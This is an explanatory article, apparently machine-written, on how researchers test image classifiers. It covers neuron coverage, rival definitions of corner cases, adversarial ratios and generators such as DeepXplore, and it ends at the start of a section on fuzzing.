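# Counting corner cases and adversarial ratios in tests of image classifiers

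## What do testers of an image classifier count?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "7" for a scan of a handwritten digit or "car" for a photograph of a car. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from many labelled examples instead of having programmers write them. Even the developers mostly do not know what those rules are, which makes classifiers hard to test. Since 2017, software engineering researchers have built tools that search automatically for corner cases, meaning here images on which the classifier diverges from some reference or gives a wrong label. Papers about these tools often report how many corner cases a tool found, and some also report the adversarial ratio, which is the share of tests that are corner cases.

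### From pixels to a label

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that many of these papers use, consists of images of 28 by 28 pixels. For the program each image is a list of 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a small computing unit. It multiplies every number that arrives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. An activation function then turns the sum into the neuron's output, its activation. Under the most popular choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, a negative sum becomes zero and a positive one passes unchanged:

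$$u = b + \sum_h w_h v_h, \qquad v = \max(0, u)$$

Here the $v_h$ are the outputs of the previous layer, the $w_h$ are the weights, $b$ is the bias and $v$ is the activation.

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example with two input values, 0 and 1, and all biases set to zero. One neuron has the weights 4 and 1, so its sum is 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 and it outputs 1. A neighbouring neuron has the weights 0 and −2, so its sum is −2. It outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the next layer.

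The last layer has one neuron per class, so a digit classifier has ten. Their values are the class scores, and the label is the class with the largest score. Suppose the neuron for "7" holds 8.1 and the neuron for "1" holds 7.9. The label is 7. If a slight change to the pixels raises the score for "1" by 0.25, the label becomes 1. Most of the tools in this field exploit the fact that such a small change in the scores can change the label.

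The training procedure adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error on MNIST's 60,000 training images, each of which comes with its correct digit. The trained network's accuracy is the share it labels correctly of a further 10,000 test images, which are not used in training. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the paper that began this line of work, tested three small networks of the LeNet family, a design from the 1990s, with accuracies between 98.3% and 99.0%.

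Accuracy measures performance on images like those in the test set. Pei and colleagues argue that a test set may exercise only a small part of what the network has learned. They imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network might mistake a picture that activates both, such as one of a clown, for a car. Few test sets contain clowns, so ordinary testing would probably miss the error.

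### Why code coverage says little about a learned model

The standard way to find untested parts of ordinary software is to measure code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have executed. A statement coverage score of 100% means that every statement ran at least once. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular hexadecimal number. Random tests will almost certainly miss that number, but a coverage report will show that one branch of the code never ran, and a tester can then look at it. However, Sun and colleagues (2019) call it arguable how far coverage ensures correct functionality.

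A coverage report is close to useless for a neural network, for reasons Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz*. In its basic form, a network is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element. The underlying software may contain many branches, but most depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's design fixes in advance. So the program runs much the same lines of code for a picture of a 3 as for a picture of an 8, but with different numbers.

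To measure the effect, Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly picked test inputs through each of fifteen networks. They compared the share of lines of Python code that ran with the share of neurons whose output exceeded 0.75 for at least one of the ten inputs. Six of the networks were image classifiers in the strict sense, three for MNIST and three for ImageNet, a collection of over ten million labelled photographs.

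| Network | Images | Neurons | Code executed | Neurons activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | MNIST | 52 | 100% | 32.7% |
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 148 | 100% | 33.1% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 268 | 100% | 25.7% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 14,888 | 100% | 1.5% |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 16,168 | 100% | 1.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 94,059 | 100% | 0.3% |

The other nine networks, which steered cars or detected malicious files, gave similar results, and the highest neuron coverage for any network was 33.1%. For most of the networks, a single input executed all of the code. Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of a test much better than code coverage does. The table supports only the narrower claim that code coverage fails because it reaches its maximum at once, whatever the images are. A measure that has not yet reached its maximum could still be a poor guide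 to errors.

### Neuron coverage

The measure in the last column is neuron coverage: the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a threshold. Write $N$ for the set of neurons, $T$ for the set of test images, $out(n, x)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on image $x$, and $t$ for the threshold. Then

$$NCov(T) = \frac{\left|\{\, n \in N : out(n, x) > t \ \text{ for at least one } x \in T \,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

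Pei and colleagues illustrate neuron coverage with a network of eight neurons. At a threshold of 0, a neuron fires if its output is positive. A picture of a red car makes five neurons fire, so coverage is 5/8 = 0.625. If we add an invented image that makes four of the same neurons and one new one fire, coverage rises to 6/8 = 0.75, because each neuron counts only once.

The formula in the 2017 paper has a "for all" sign where "for at least one" appears above. Read literally, it would count only the neurons that every image activates. The two images would then score 4/8, and a tester could never raise coverage by adding a test. But in the paper's text, a neuron is covered if its output passes the threshold "for at least one input". Gao's lecture slides, *Summary on DeepXplore* (2018), correct the sign using the paper's pseudo-code, and Huang and colleagues use "there exists" in their general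 formula for coverage.

The threshold strongly affects neuron coverage, because a higher one makes every neuron harder to cover. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75, rescaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 where the layers had different ranges. They found that all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three LeNets. Odena and Goodfellow, who count any positive output as activation, cite a result in which 25 random MNIST images covered nearly all the neurons of a classifier. The networks differ, but the threshold probably explains much of the gap, so a neuron coverage figure is hard to interpret without its threshold.

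Researchers still commonly introduce neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) does. The analogy is loose. A statement either runs or does not, but *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) points out that every test of a network exercises almost every neuron, and that behaviour changes because the output values change. Code coverage also assumes that inputs which run the same code are alike for testing purposes. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that this assumption does not hold for networks, where a barely altered image can get a different label. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers on testing by coverage and listed the link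 between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### The parts of a test

A test suite is the set of images on which testers run a classifier to judge it. It may be an existing set, such as MNIST's 10,000 test images, but in this field a program usually makes the images. Guo and colleagues describe the common procedure, in which a tool takes some existing images, called seeds, and alters them repeatedly to make new test images. The tool uses coverage as feedback to choose which seeds to alter and how, and it stops when it reaches a set level of coverage or runs out of computing resources. The program that alters the seeds is called the generator. DeepXplore, for example, brightens or darkens a seed, or covers parts of it with black rectangles.

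Testers then need a rule, called the oracle, for deciding whether the classifier's answer to each new image is right. For a collected photograph, the oracle is the label that a person gave it, but a newly generated image has no label. Huang and colleagues use human judgement as the standard, so the network errs on a legitimate input when its label differs from the one a person would give. Asking people about thousands of generated images is slow and expensive, so testers use substitutes. Pei and colleagues compared several networks built for the same task and treated disagreement among them as a sign of error. Others compare the classifier's label for the new image with the label of the seed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still lists the shortage of good oracles among the major limitations of applying traditional software testing to machine learning.

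An adversarial example is an image that is close to a correctly labelled one but gets a different label from the classifier. In Huang and colleagues' definition, a person and the network must agree on the original image, and the altered image must lie within a fixed distance of it. The person must still give the altered image the original label, and the network must not. Testers can measure the distance, for example, as the largest change to any single pixel or as the sum of all the changes. In one of Huang and colleagues' illustrations, changing a single pixel in a picture of a green traffic light leads a network to classify it as red. The definition does not require an attacker. The adversarial ratio can also include images that are not adversarial examples, because some papers count every disagreement between networks in the numerator, including those that follow from large and plainly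 visible changes.

Testers also need to distinguish failures from faults. A failure is one wrong answer, and a fault is the underlying cause, which may produce many failures. In ordinary software the fault might be a single line of code, but in a classifier it often lies in the training data. Pei and colleagues deliberately created such a fault by training a LeNet-5 on a copy of MNIST in which 30% of the nines were labeled 1. A generator could produce any number of nines that this network classifies as ones, and all of those failures would result from the same bad labels.

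### 483 out of 550

Sekhon and Fleming (2019) report both a count of corner cases and an adversarial ratio in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, a short paper that proposes a finer coverage criterion. They tested 550 inputs and found an average of 483 corner cases across three MNIST networks, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. The adversarial ratio is 483/550, or 87.8%.

Networks of the same three designs had labelled more than 98% of ordinary test images correctly. The two results are compatible because MNIST's test images are a sample of digits that people wrote, while the 550 inputs came from a search for failures. The 87.8% is therefore not an error rate in the everyday sense, since it depends on the generator and the oracle as well as the classifier.

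Sekhon and Fleming treat the adversarial ratio as a mark of quality and write that ideally it "must be high". Pei and colleagues had already warned against judging tests of vision models by the number of disagreements alone, because tiny changes to an image that already causes one can produce many more with the same root cause. The models in both papers are out of date, and results from a LeNet with at most 268 neurons are not evidence about the classifiers of 2026. Testers still count, however. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) reports a "Number of Failures", which counts the generated images that get a different label from their seed, and states that these failures are violations of stability, not correctness.

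The number of corner cases shows which of two test suites is better only if the corner cases are real errors, they come from many different faults, and the tester can learn something from them about how the classifier will behave in use. Otherwise, a suite of 550 images with 483 corner cases is not necessarily better than one of the same size with 50.

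## When does an image count as a corner case?

Researchers have no agreed definition of a corner case. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* (Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick, 2024) sorts the definitions in use into four groups: an input on which a model behaves wrongly, an input that matters for the task, an anomaly, and an input from which the model would learn a lot in further training. Most papers that count corner cases in image classifiers focus on wrong behaviour, but some judge it against other models, some against a person's label, and some against a nearby image whose label is already known.

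### Disagreement between models

Write $F_1, \dots, F_n$ for the models that DeepXplore compares and $F_i(x)$ for the label that model $i$ gives to image $x$. The image is a difference-inducing input if at least two labels differ:

$$F_i(x) \neq F_j(x) \quad \text{for some } i, j$$

All the models must first give the seed the same label, so that any later disagreement comes from the alteration. Nobody has to label the seed or the new image by hand.

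If an image has one right label and two models disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. To label images for retraining, Pei and colleagues proposed a majority vote, assuming that most of the models are more likely to be right than one. They acknowledged that comparing models misses any mistake that all of them share. They considered this a minor problem because developers build and train most networks independently. That argument is not very convincing for their own digit classifiers, which belonged to one family of designs and were trained on the same 60,000 images.

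Whether an image counts also depends on which models the tester compares. Pei and colleagues trained variants of LeNet-1 and measured how many steps DeepXplore needed to find a first disagreement with the original. DeepXplore found none within 1,000 steps when the two training sets differed by a single image, but needed only 257 steps on average when they differed by 10,000. A tester can therefore raise the number of corner cases by adding a very different model to the comparison, without changing the other models.

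### A person's label

The most direct definition compares the classifier's label $f(x)$ with the label $h(x)$ that a person would give. The image is an error if

$$f(x) \neq h(x)$$

Ordinary test accuracy depends on this definition. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes agreement with perfect human perception on every possible input as the ultimate safety requirement. The paper sets this requirement aside as impractical because there are too many inputs for people to label.

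A comparison with human labels needs only one model, and it catches mistakes that several models share. But it requires a human label $h(x)$, which some images don't have. A 4 with a nearly closed top may look like a 9 to half of the people who see it. Heidecker and colleagues give the example of a trike shown to a classifier with classes for four-wheelers and motorbikes, neither of which fits.

The right label can also depend on the task. In another example from Heidecker and colleagues, a model meant to detect pedestrians and other vulnerable road users detects a person printed in an advertisement on a cab. They write that the model technically did nothing wrong, but they still count the image as a corner case because the person is not real.

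### A nearby image with a known label

Sun and colleagues use a compromise that they also find in many earlier works. They start from a finite set $X$ of correctly labelled images. A new image $x'$ passes the oracle if some image in $X$ is close to it and gets the same label from the classifier:

$$\|x - x'\|_p \le b \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for some } x \in X$$

$\|x - x'\|_p$ is a distance between the two images, and $b$ is the largest distance that still counts as close. If two close images have different labels, Sun and colleagues call the pair an adversarial example without having a person check the new image. The 2026 tool for Bayesian-guided testing uses the same idea.

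The subscript $p$ shows which distance is used. The Manhattan distance ($p = 1$) is the sum of all the pixel changes, the Euclidean distance ($p = 2$) is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the Chebyshev distance ($p = \infty$) is the largest single change. Sun and colleagues say there is no consensus on which is best and that the answer probably depends on the problem.

The choice matters a great deal. Take an MNIST image of 784 pixels, scaled so that black is 0 and white is 1, and consider three changes to it:

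| Change | Manhattan | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight pixels turn from black to white | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1, which lowers the contrast | 78.4 | 2.80 | 0.1 |

A thin bar of eight white pixels across the top of a 1 could turn it into a 7. The loss of contrast leaves every digit readable. Yet the bar is a much smaller change by Manhattan distance, and the two changes are almost equal by Euclidean distance. The loss of contrast is the smaller change by Chebyshev distance, but that distance is the same for the bar as for a single harmless white dot.

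The bound $b$ is also hard to choose. If it is too small, the oracle excludes most of the alterations that a camera would meet in practice, such as a change in lighting. If it is too large, the new image may no longer show what the old one showed. With the Chebyshev distance and $b = 0.5$, for example, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within the bound of every image in MNIST. It passes the oracle whatever digit the classifier reports, because some labelled image of that digit is close enough. It also forms adversarial examples with correctly classified images of the other nine digits.

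Read literally, the definition also means that an image with no labelled neighbour within $b$ fails the oracle, even though no label contradicts the classifier's answer. Generators mostly avoid this problem because they make each new image from a known seed and keep it close to that seed.

Sun and colleagues treat $b$ as specific to the problem. They plot the share of adversarial examples within each distance of the original instead of defending one value of $b$. This is more informative than a single count because readers can see how many corner cases would remain under a stricter bound.

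Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, also use small changes, but they count the original image rather than the altered one. They define an image $x$ as a corner case if a change no larger than a small constant $\varepsilon$ can lead the classifier to a label other than the true label of $x$. This includes images that the classifier already gets wrong, as well as images that it gets right but that lie near a decision boundary, the border in the space of images where the classifier's label changes. For example, a 7 with a score of 8.1 for "7" and 7.9 for "1" is probably a corner case, even though the classifier labels it correctly.

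### Five images and three models

An invented example shows how far the definitions can diverge. Three models label five images of digits, A to E. People agree that A to D show a 7 but disagree about E.

| Image | Person's label | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Do the models disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | No |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| D | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Yes |
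| E | None agreed | 4 | 9 | 9 | Yes |

The models disagree on B, D and E, so counting disagreements gives three corner cases. If we instead count the images on which at least one model contradicts the person's label, we also get three, but they are B, C and D. Counting disagreements misses C, where all the models make the same mistake, and includes E, where nobody can say which model is wrong.

The difference grows when a tester evaluates a single model. Model 3 is wrong on B and C, but a majority vote finds it wrong on B and D, because Models 1 and 2 are both wrong on D and outvote it. The vote gets the number of errors right, but Model 3 classified D correctly. Model 2 is wrong on C and D, and the vote finds no errors in it. Model 1 is wrong on the same two images, and the vote counts only E as an error.

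Now suppose that A to D came from a 7 and E from a clear 4, that each image lies within the bound of its seed, and that every model labelled the seeds correctly. If we compare model 3's label for each image with its label for the seed, it fails on B, C and E. This way we detect the shared mistake on C and do not count D as an error for model 3. We still count E as an error, because the seed was a 4 and the model answers 9, although the alteration has made the digit ambiguous.

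By the people's labels, the three models make two errors each, but a majority vote ranks model 2 first and model 3 last. This result depends on the invented labels, and a five-image example can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen in real tests. But it does show that two equal counts can be counts of different images.

### Activations outside the training range

Other researchers use the term for images that produce unusual neuron outputs, whether or not the network labels them correctly. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) run all the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron $n$, $low_n$ and $high_n$. They call the range between these values the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region.

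For a whole network the rule is asymmetrical. The network is in its major function region if every neuron stays within its range, and in its corner-case region if at least one neuron leaves it:

$$\phi(x, n) < low_n \ \text{ or } \ \phi(x, n) > high_n \quad \text{for some } n$$

Here $\phi(x,n)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on image $x$. ResNet50 has 94,059 neurons, and an image counts as a corner case if just one of them exceeds its highest training value even slightly.

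This definition does not use labels or identify errors. A training image can never be a corner case, even if the network misclassifies it, because the training images set the limits of each neuron's range. Ordinary test images can be corner cases. Each neuron has one region below its range and one above it, so LeNet-1, with 52 neurons, has 104 such regions. The 10,000 MNIST test images reached 45 of them, or 43.3%. In LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, the same images reached 9.1% and 8.6%. These networks are now very old, but the results still show that, under this definition, corner cases can be found without searching for failures.

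An image in a corner-case region is not necessarily an error, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that it is. They write that defects can lie both inside and outside these regions, and they recommend testing inside them because ordinary test data rarely fall there.

### Surprise

The corner-case region shows only whether a neuron left its range, not by how much. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) object to this loss of information in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* and propose a continuous measure. They list a network's activations on an image, which they call the activation trace, and measure how much it differs from the traces of the training images.

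One version of the measure uses the training traces to estimate the probability density at the new trace, which reflects how common similar traces are. It defines surprise as the negative logarithm of that density, so a rarer trace has a higher value.

The other version uses distances between traces and suits classifiers better. Suppose the classifier labels a new image "7". The tester finds the closest trace among the training images that the classifier also labels "7" and measures the distance to it, $dist_a$. From that training image, the tester then measures the distance to the closest trace with any other label, $dist_b$. The surprise is the ratio

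$$DSA(x) = \frac{dist_a}{dist_b}$$

If the new image is 6 units from the nearest image of a 7, and that image is 8 units from the nearest image of another class, the surprise is 0.75. A new image 2 units from the same 7 has a surprise of 0.25.

The calculation uses the label that the classifier predicts, so the new image needs no human label. Using the predicted label also means that some misclassified images have low surprise. If a badly written 7 produces almost the same trace as the 1s in the training set, and the classifier labels it "1", its surprise is close to zero.

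The measure has no natural cutoff for corner cases, so anyone counting them must choose a threshold. A higher value does not always make an image a better test. Kim and colleagues want test inputs that are "sufficiently but not overtly surprising", and point out that a picture of a traffic sign is irrelevant to a classifier of animal photographs.

Ouyang and colleagues adapted the distance version to detect corner cases as they define them. They noticed that an odd image gets a low value if the training set contains a very similar odd image, because $dist_a$ is then almost zero. One of their variants replaces the nearest neighbour with the centre of a small group of neighbours. The resulting value is still an indirect sign of a corner case, whereas their definition refers to the true label.

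### Rare and dangerous situations

In research on automated driving, a corner case is usually a situation on the road. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for unexpected and possibly dangerous situations. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) stresses that such situations did not occur in training, so ordinary perception methods often fail to detect them. *VLM-C4L* (2025) likewise uses the term for rare, unexpected scenarios, such as unusual objects, conditions or behaviour, that challenge a car's perception and decision-making.

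A horse on a motorway is a rare and dangerous situation even if the car's software correctly labels it "horse". An invisible change to a picture of an ordinary parked car can produce a wrong label even though nothing rare has happened on the road. A count of difference-inducing inputs therefore does not measure how many rare driving situations a tester has tried.

Heidecker and colleagues try to bring relevance and the model's performance into one definition. They take the expected loss, the average penalty for a wrong answer given how probable each true label is, and multiply it by a weight $w$ for the importance of the case. For a classifier, $x$ is a corner case if even the best possible answer $\hat{y}$ leaves a weighted loss above a threshold $\tau$:

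$$\min_{\hat{y}} \sum_y w(x, y, c)\, l(y, \hat{y})\, p(y \mid x) > \tau$$

Here $l$ is the penalty, $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the true label is $y$, and $c$ is the context, such as the distance to an object. The paper prints "arg min" instead of "min", which would compare a label with the threshold. Its wording makes clear that the loss should be compared with the threshold.

Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.3. If a sign is a 30 km/h limit with probability 0.6 and a no-passing sign with probability 0.4, the best answer has an expected loss of 0.4. With a weight of 1, this loss is above $\tau$, so the image is a corner case. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the expected loss is 0.05 and the image is not a corner case. But if the sign is important enough to have a weight of 10, the weighted loss for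 those same probabilities is 0.5, which makes the image a corner case.

The weight is necessary because Heidecker and colleagues do not want every image near a decision boundary to count as a corner case. Ouyang and colleagues count all such images, so the two definitions conflict. The tester chooses both the weight and the threshold, and a different choice gives a different number of corner cases from the same images.

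Heidecker and colleagues say their measure can detect corner cases after deployment without true labels. Testers must then estimate the probabilities, which Heidecker and colleagues acknowledge is difficult and prone to error. If the estimates come from the model itself, a confident mistake will look safe. A model that gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong sign has an estimated loss of only 0.01.

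A more recent proposal, *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), uses the distribution of the underlying data instead of hand-written lists of scenarios. Its method recognises corner cases in individual samples, and its tests include combined corner cases, which the researchers made by adding fog to the existing Lost & Found dataset. This approach is closer to measuring surprise than to counting errors, because an image can be far from the usual data and still get the right label.

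### Which definitions can include a correct answer?

The definitions differ in what a tester needs before counting and in whether an image that the classifier labels correctly can count as a corner case.

| Definition | Human labels needed | Models needed | Can include a correctly classified image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (Pei and colleagues) | None | At least two | Yes, for the models that are right |
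| Difference from a person's label | One for each test image | One | No |
| Difference from a nearby image (Sun and colleagues) | One for the nearby image | One | Yes, if the alteration changed the true label |
| Wrong label after a small change (Ouyang and colleagues) | One for the original image | One | Yes |
| Activation outside the training range (Ma and colleagues) | None for the new image | One, with its training data | Yes |
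| Surprise (Kim and colleagues) | None for the new image | One, with its training data | Yes |
| Weighted expected loss (Heidecker and colleagues) | None after deployment | One | Yes |
| Rare or dangerous driving situation | None, but someone must define what is rare or dangerous | None | Yes |

Comparing the classifier's output with a person's label is the only criterion that guarantees every counted image is an error, and the only one that requires a human label for every test image. Tools that find thousands of corner cases automatically use a substitute for the human label, so their counts can include images the classifier got right. This problem grows with how often the substitute disagrees with human labels, which testers can measure only by having people label at least a sample of the images.

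## How does a generator find thousands of corner cases?

Once a tester has a substitute for the human label, a computer can check each new image immediately, so it can repeat a short loop many thousands of times: alter an image, run the classifier, check the label, and alter the image again. Generators differ mainly in how they choose the next alteration. DeepXplore is a good place to start because Pei and colleagues set out its loop in full and many later tools kept most of it.

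### One seed, step by step

Suppose three digit classifiers all label a seed "7". DeepXplore picks one of the three at random and changes the image so that this model's label moves away from "7" while the other two keep theirs. To do so, it moves the image in whatever direction increases a single number, the joint objective:

$$obj(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} p_k(x) \;-\; \lambda_1\, p_j(x) \;+\; \lambda_2\, f_n(x)$$

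Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to the agreed class, and $j$ is the model picked at random. The last term, $f_n(x)$, is the output of a neuron $n$ that no test image has activated yet. DeepXplore picks a new neuron of this kind at random at each step.

Suppose the three models give "7" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the third is the chosen model. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, and ignoring the neuron term, the objective is 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.95. After one alteration, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.84 and 0.60, and the objective is 1.12. The alteration counts as progress because the third model's probability fell much more than the other two.

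A larger $\lambda_1$ puts more weight on lowering the chosen model's probability and less on keeping the other models' predictions unchanged. A larger $\lambda_2$ puts more weight on activating unused neurons and less on making the models disagree. The activation threshold $t$ determines which neurons count as unused.

To find the direction, DeepXplore computes the gradient of the objective, which gives the rate at which the objective would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation works backwards through the layers by the chain rule, much as in training, but DeepXplore uses the result to change the image instead of the weights. It multiplies the gradient by a step size $s$ and adds the product to the image. If $s$ is too small, the search needs many steps, and if it is too large, the image may jump back and forth around the best point.

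Following the raw gradient would add odd-looking noise to the image, so DeepXplore first applies a constraint. Under the lighting constraint, every pixel must change by the same amount, and the sign of the gradient's average entry determines whether the image becomes brighter or darker. A small enough change of this kind still increases the objective, because the objective's slope under a uniform change is the sum of the gradient's entries, which has the same sign as their average. Two other constraints imitate an obstructed camera. One confines all changes to a single rectangle, which DeepXplore can place anywhere, and the other only allows small patches to darken, like dirt on a lens.

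After each step the models label the altered image. If the chosen model's label now differs from the others', DeepXplore saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and goes on to the next seed. It cycles through the seeds until it reaches the neuron coverage the tester set.

### The counts from 2,000 seeds

Pei and colleagues ran this loop on 2,000 randomly selected seeds for each network. For images, they used only the lighting constraint. They give a separate count for each network, presumably the network whose probability the tool was lowering.

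| Network | Images | Accuracy | Difference-inducing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | MNIST | 98.33% | 1,073 |
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 98.59% | 1,968 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 98.96% | 827 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 92.6% | 1,969 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 92.7% | 1,976 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 96.43% | 1,996 |

The ImageNet accuracies are top-5 figures, which means that an answer is right if the correct class is among the model's five most probable.

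Because the loop moves to the next seed after the first disagreement, one pass over 2,000 seeds can give at most 2,000 inputs. DeepXplore found close to 2,000 for the ImageNet networks and all 2,000 for three detectors of malicious Android apps. It took about a second per input on average on an ordinary laptop.

More accurate networks sometimes produced more differences. LeNet-4 was slightly more accurate than LeNet-1 but produced nearly twice as many, and ResNet50, the most accurate of the ImageNet networks, produced the most in that group. The counts for these old networks are mainly useful as an example of what a well-tuned search can find in networks that do well on ordinary tests.

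For the image classifiers, Pei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1, $\lambda_2$ to 0.1, the step size $s$ to 10 and $t$ to 0. They write that they chose these settings by experiment to maximise both the rate of finding differences and neuron coverage. Step size can have a large effect. On ImageNet, the average time to the first difference was 9.3 seconds with a step size of 0.01, 1.06 seconds with 10, and 6.66 seconds with 100. Raising $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 3 had a milder effect, increasing the time from 1.55 to 1.85 seconds.

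The thousands in the table come from running the tool on 2,000 seeds, and more seeds would presumably have produced higher counts. Coverage alone would have required far fewer images. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues ran the tool until it had activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. That took about 7 seconds and 9 seeds for the MNIST networks, and under 46 seconds and 35 seeds for the ImageNet networks.

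### A different reference gives a different count

DeepXplore looks for images that lie between the decision boundaries of two models. If the boundaries nearly coincide, there is little space between them and the search takes longer. In an experiment with variants of LeNet-1, Pei and colleagues separately changed the training images, the number of training epochs (passes through those images), and the number of filters in each convolutional layer. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. The figures are the average numbers of steps to the first disagreement over 100 seeds.

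| Property changed | Smallest difference | Second | Third | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters per layer | 1 filter: 69.6 steps | 2: 53.9 | 3: 33.1 | 4: 18.7 |
| Training epochs | 5 epochs: 453.8 steps | 10: 433.9 | 20: 348.7 | 40: 210 |
| Training images | 1 image: none in 1,000 steps | 100: 616.1 | 1,000: 503.7 | 10,000: 256.9 |

One extra filter made disagreement far easier to find than 40 extra epochs of training did, perhaps because LeNet-1 is so small that one filter is a substantial part of it.

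The original LeNet-1 is the same network in every cell. If a tester allowed 50 steps per seed, they would probably report a disagreement for most seeds with the four-filter variant as the reference, but for few with the variant trained on 100 different images. Differences between the networks may also partly explain the near-ceiling counts on ImageNet, since VGG and ResNet have quite different designs. ImageNet classifiers also have more ways to disagree because they choose among 1,000 classes, many of them similar, rather than ten digits.

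### Coverage first, labels afterwards

Sun and colleagues work in the reverse order. Their generator first searches for images that meet a coverage condition, and they then check whether the labels differ.

Their conditions adapt a rule from aircraft software testing, which requires tests to show that each condition in a program can affect a decision by itself. In a network, the "condition" is a neuron and the "decision" is a neuron in the next layer. The strictest version requires two images between which the first neuron switches on or off, all the others in its layer keep their state, and the second neuron also switches. In a small example network, changing the input from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1) lowers one neuron's sum from 0.4 to −1, turning it off. The two neurons beside it keep their state (a sum of exactly zero counts as on), and a neuron in the next layer also turns off, going from 0.8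 to −14.

Sun and colleagues find such pairs in two ways. The first uses linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. A network of ReLU neurons is not linear, but it becomes linear once we fix which neurons are on and off. The method takes the on-off pattern of an existing image, switches the required neurons, and uses a solver to look for the closest image, by Chebyshev distance, that produces the new pattern. The solver will find such an image if one exists, but the method is practical only for small and medium-sized networks.

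For larger networks, the generator uses a gradient search. It starts from a second image near the first and checks the condition at each step. If neurons that should have stayed the same have switched, the search moves the second image closer to the first. Otherwise, it moves the second image further away. The search stops after a fixed number of steps and can fail to find a pair even when one exists.

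On ten small MNIST networks, each at least 97% accurate, between 2.4% and 21.1% of the test pairs were adversarial, depending on the network and the condition. These shares are not directly comparable with DeepXplore's near-maximum counts, because DeepXplore stops when it has produced a disagreement, while this generator stops when a neuron has switched, whether or not the label has changed.

Other tools also try to increase coverage but use the gradient more freely. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop these tools share. The tool selects some neurons (ten in the paper's experiments) and computes the gradient of their summed output. It moves the image along that gradient for a few steps and keeps each version that increases coverage and stays close enough to the seed. It then uses the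 kept versions as starting points for further changes.

The tools differ in which neurons they select. DeepXplore chooses unactivated ones at random. Lee and colleagues' own tool, Adapt, learns its selection rule while it runs. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether the neuron is in the last quarter of the layers or has ever been active, and gives each feature a weight. Adapt selects the ten neurons with the highest weighted totals. Periodically, it takes the sets of weights that have produced the most coverage, mixes them in pairs, adds a little random noise and tries the new sets.

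This process produces many wrong labels, although no part of it aims for them. In ten minutes per seed on LeNet-5, Adapt made about 35,600 altered images, of which 3,974.5 on average were adversarial. Selecting neurons at random gave 225.3 adversarial images per seed, and DeepXplore's rule, which Lee and colleagues applied to a single model, gave 39.0.

Unlike DeepXplore's original loop, this one keeps working on a seed after its first success. In one run on LeNet-4, a version of the tool DLFuzz found an average of 1,079.7 adversarial inputs per seed over 20 seeds, but all of them, about 21,600 corner cases, came from a single picture of a digit.

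### Fuzzing

A fuzzer also uses coverage feedback, but it makes many altered copies of an image, called mutants, instead of computing a direction. The method comes from ordinary software testing, where fuzzers feed a program many variations of valid input and keep those that run new code.

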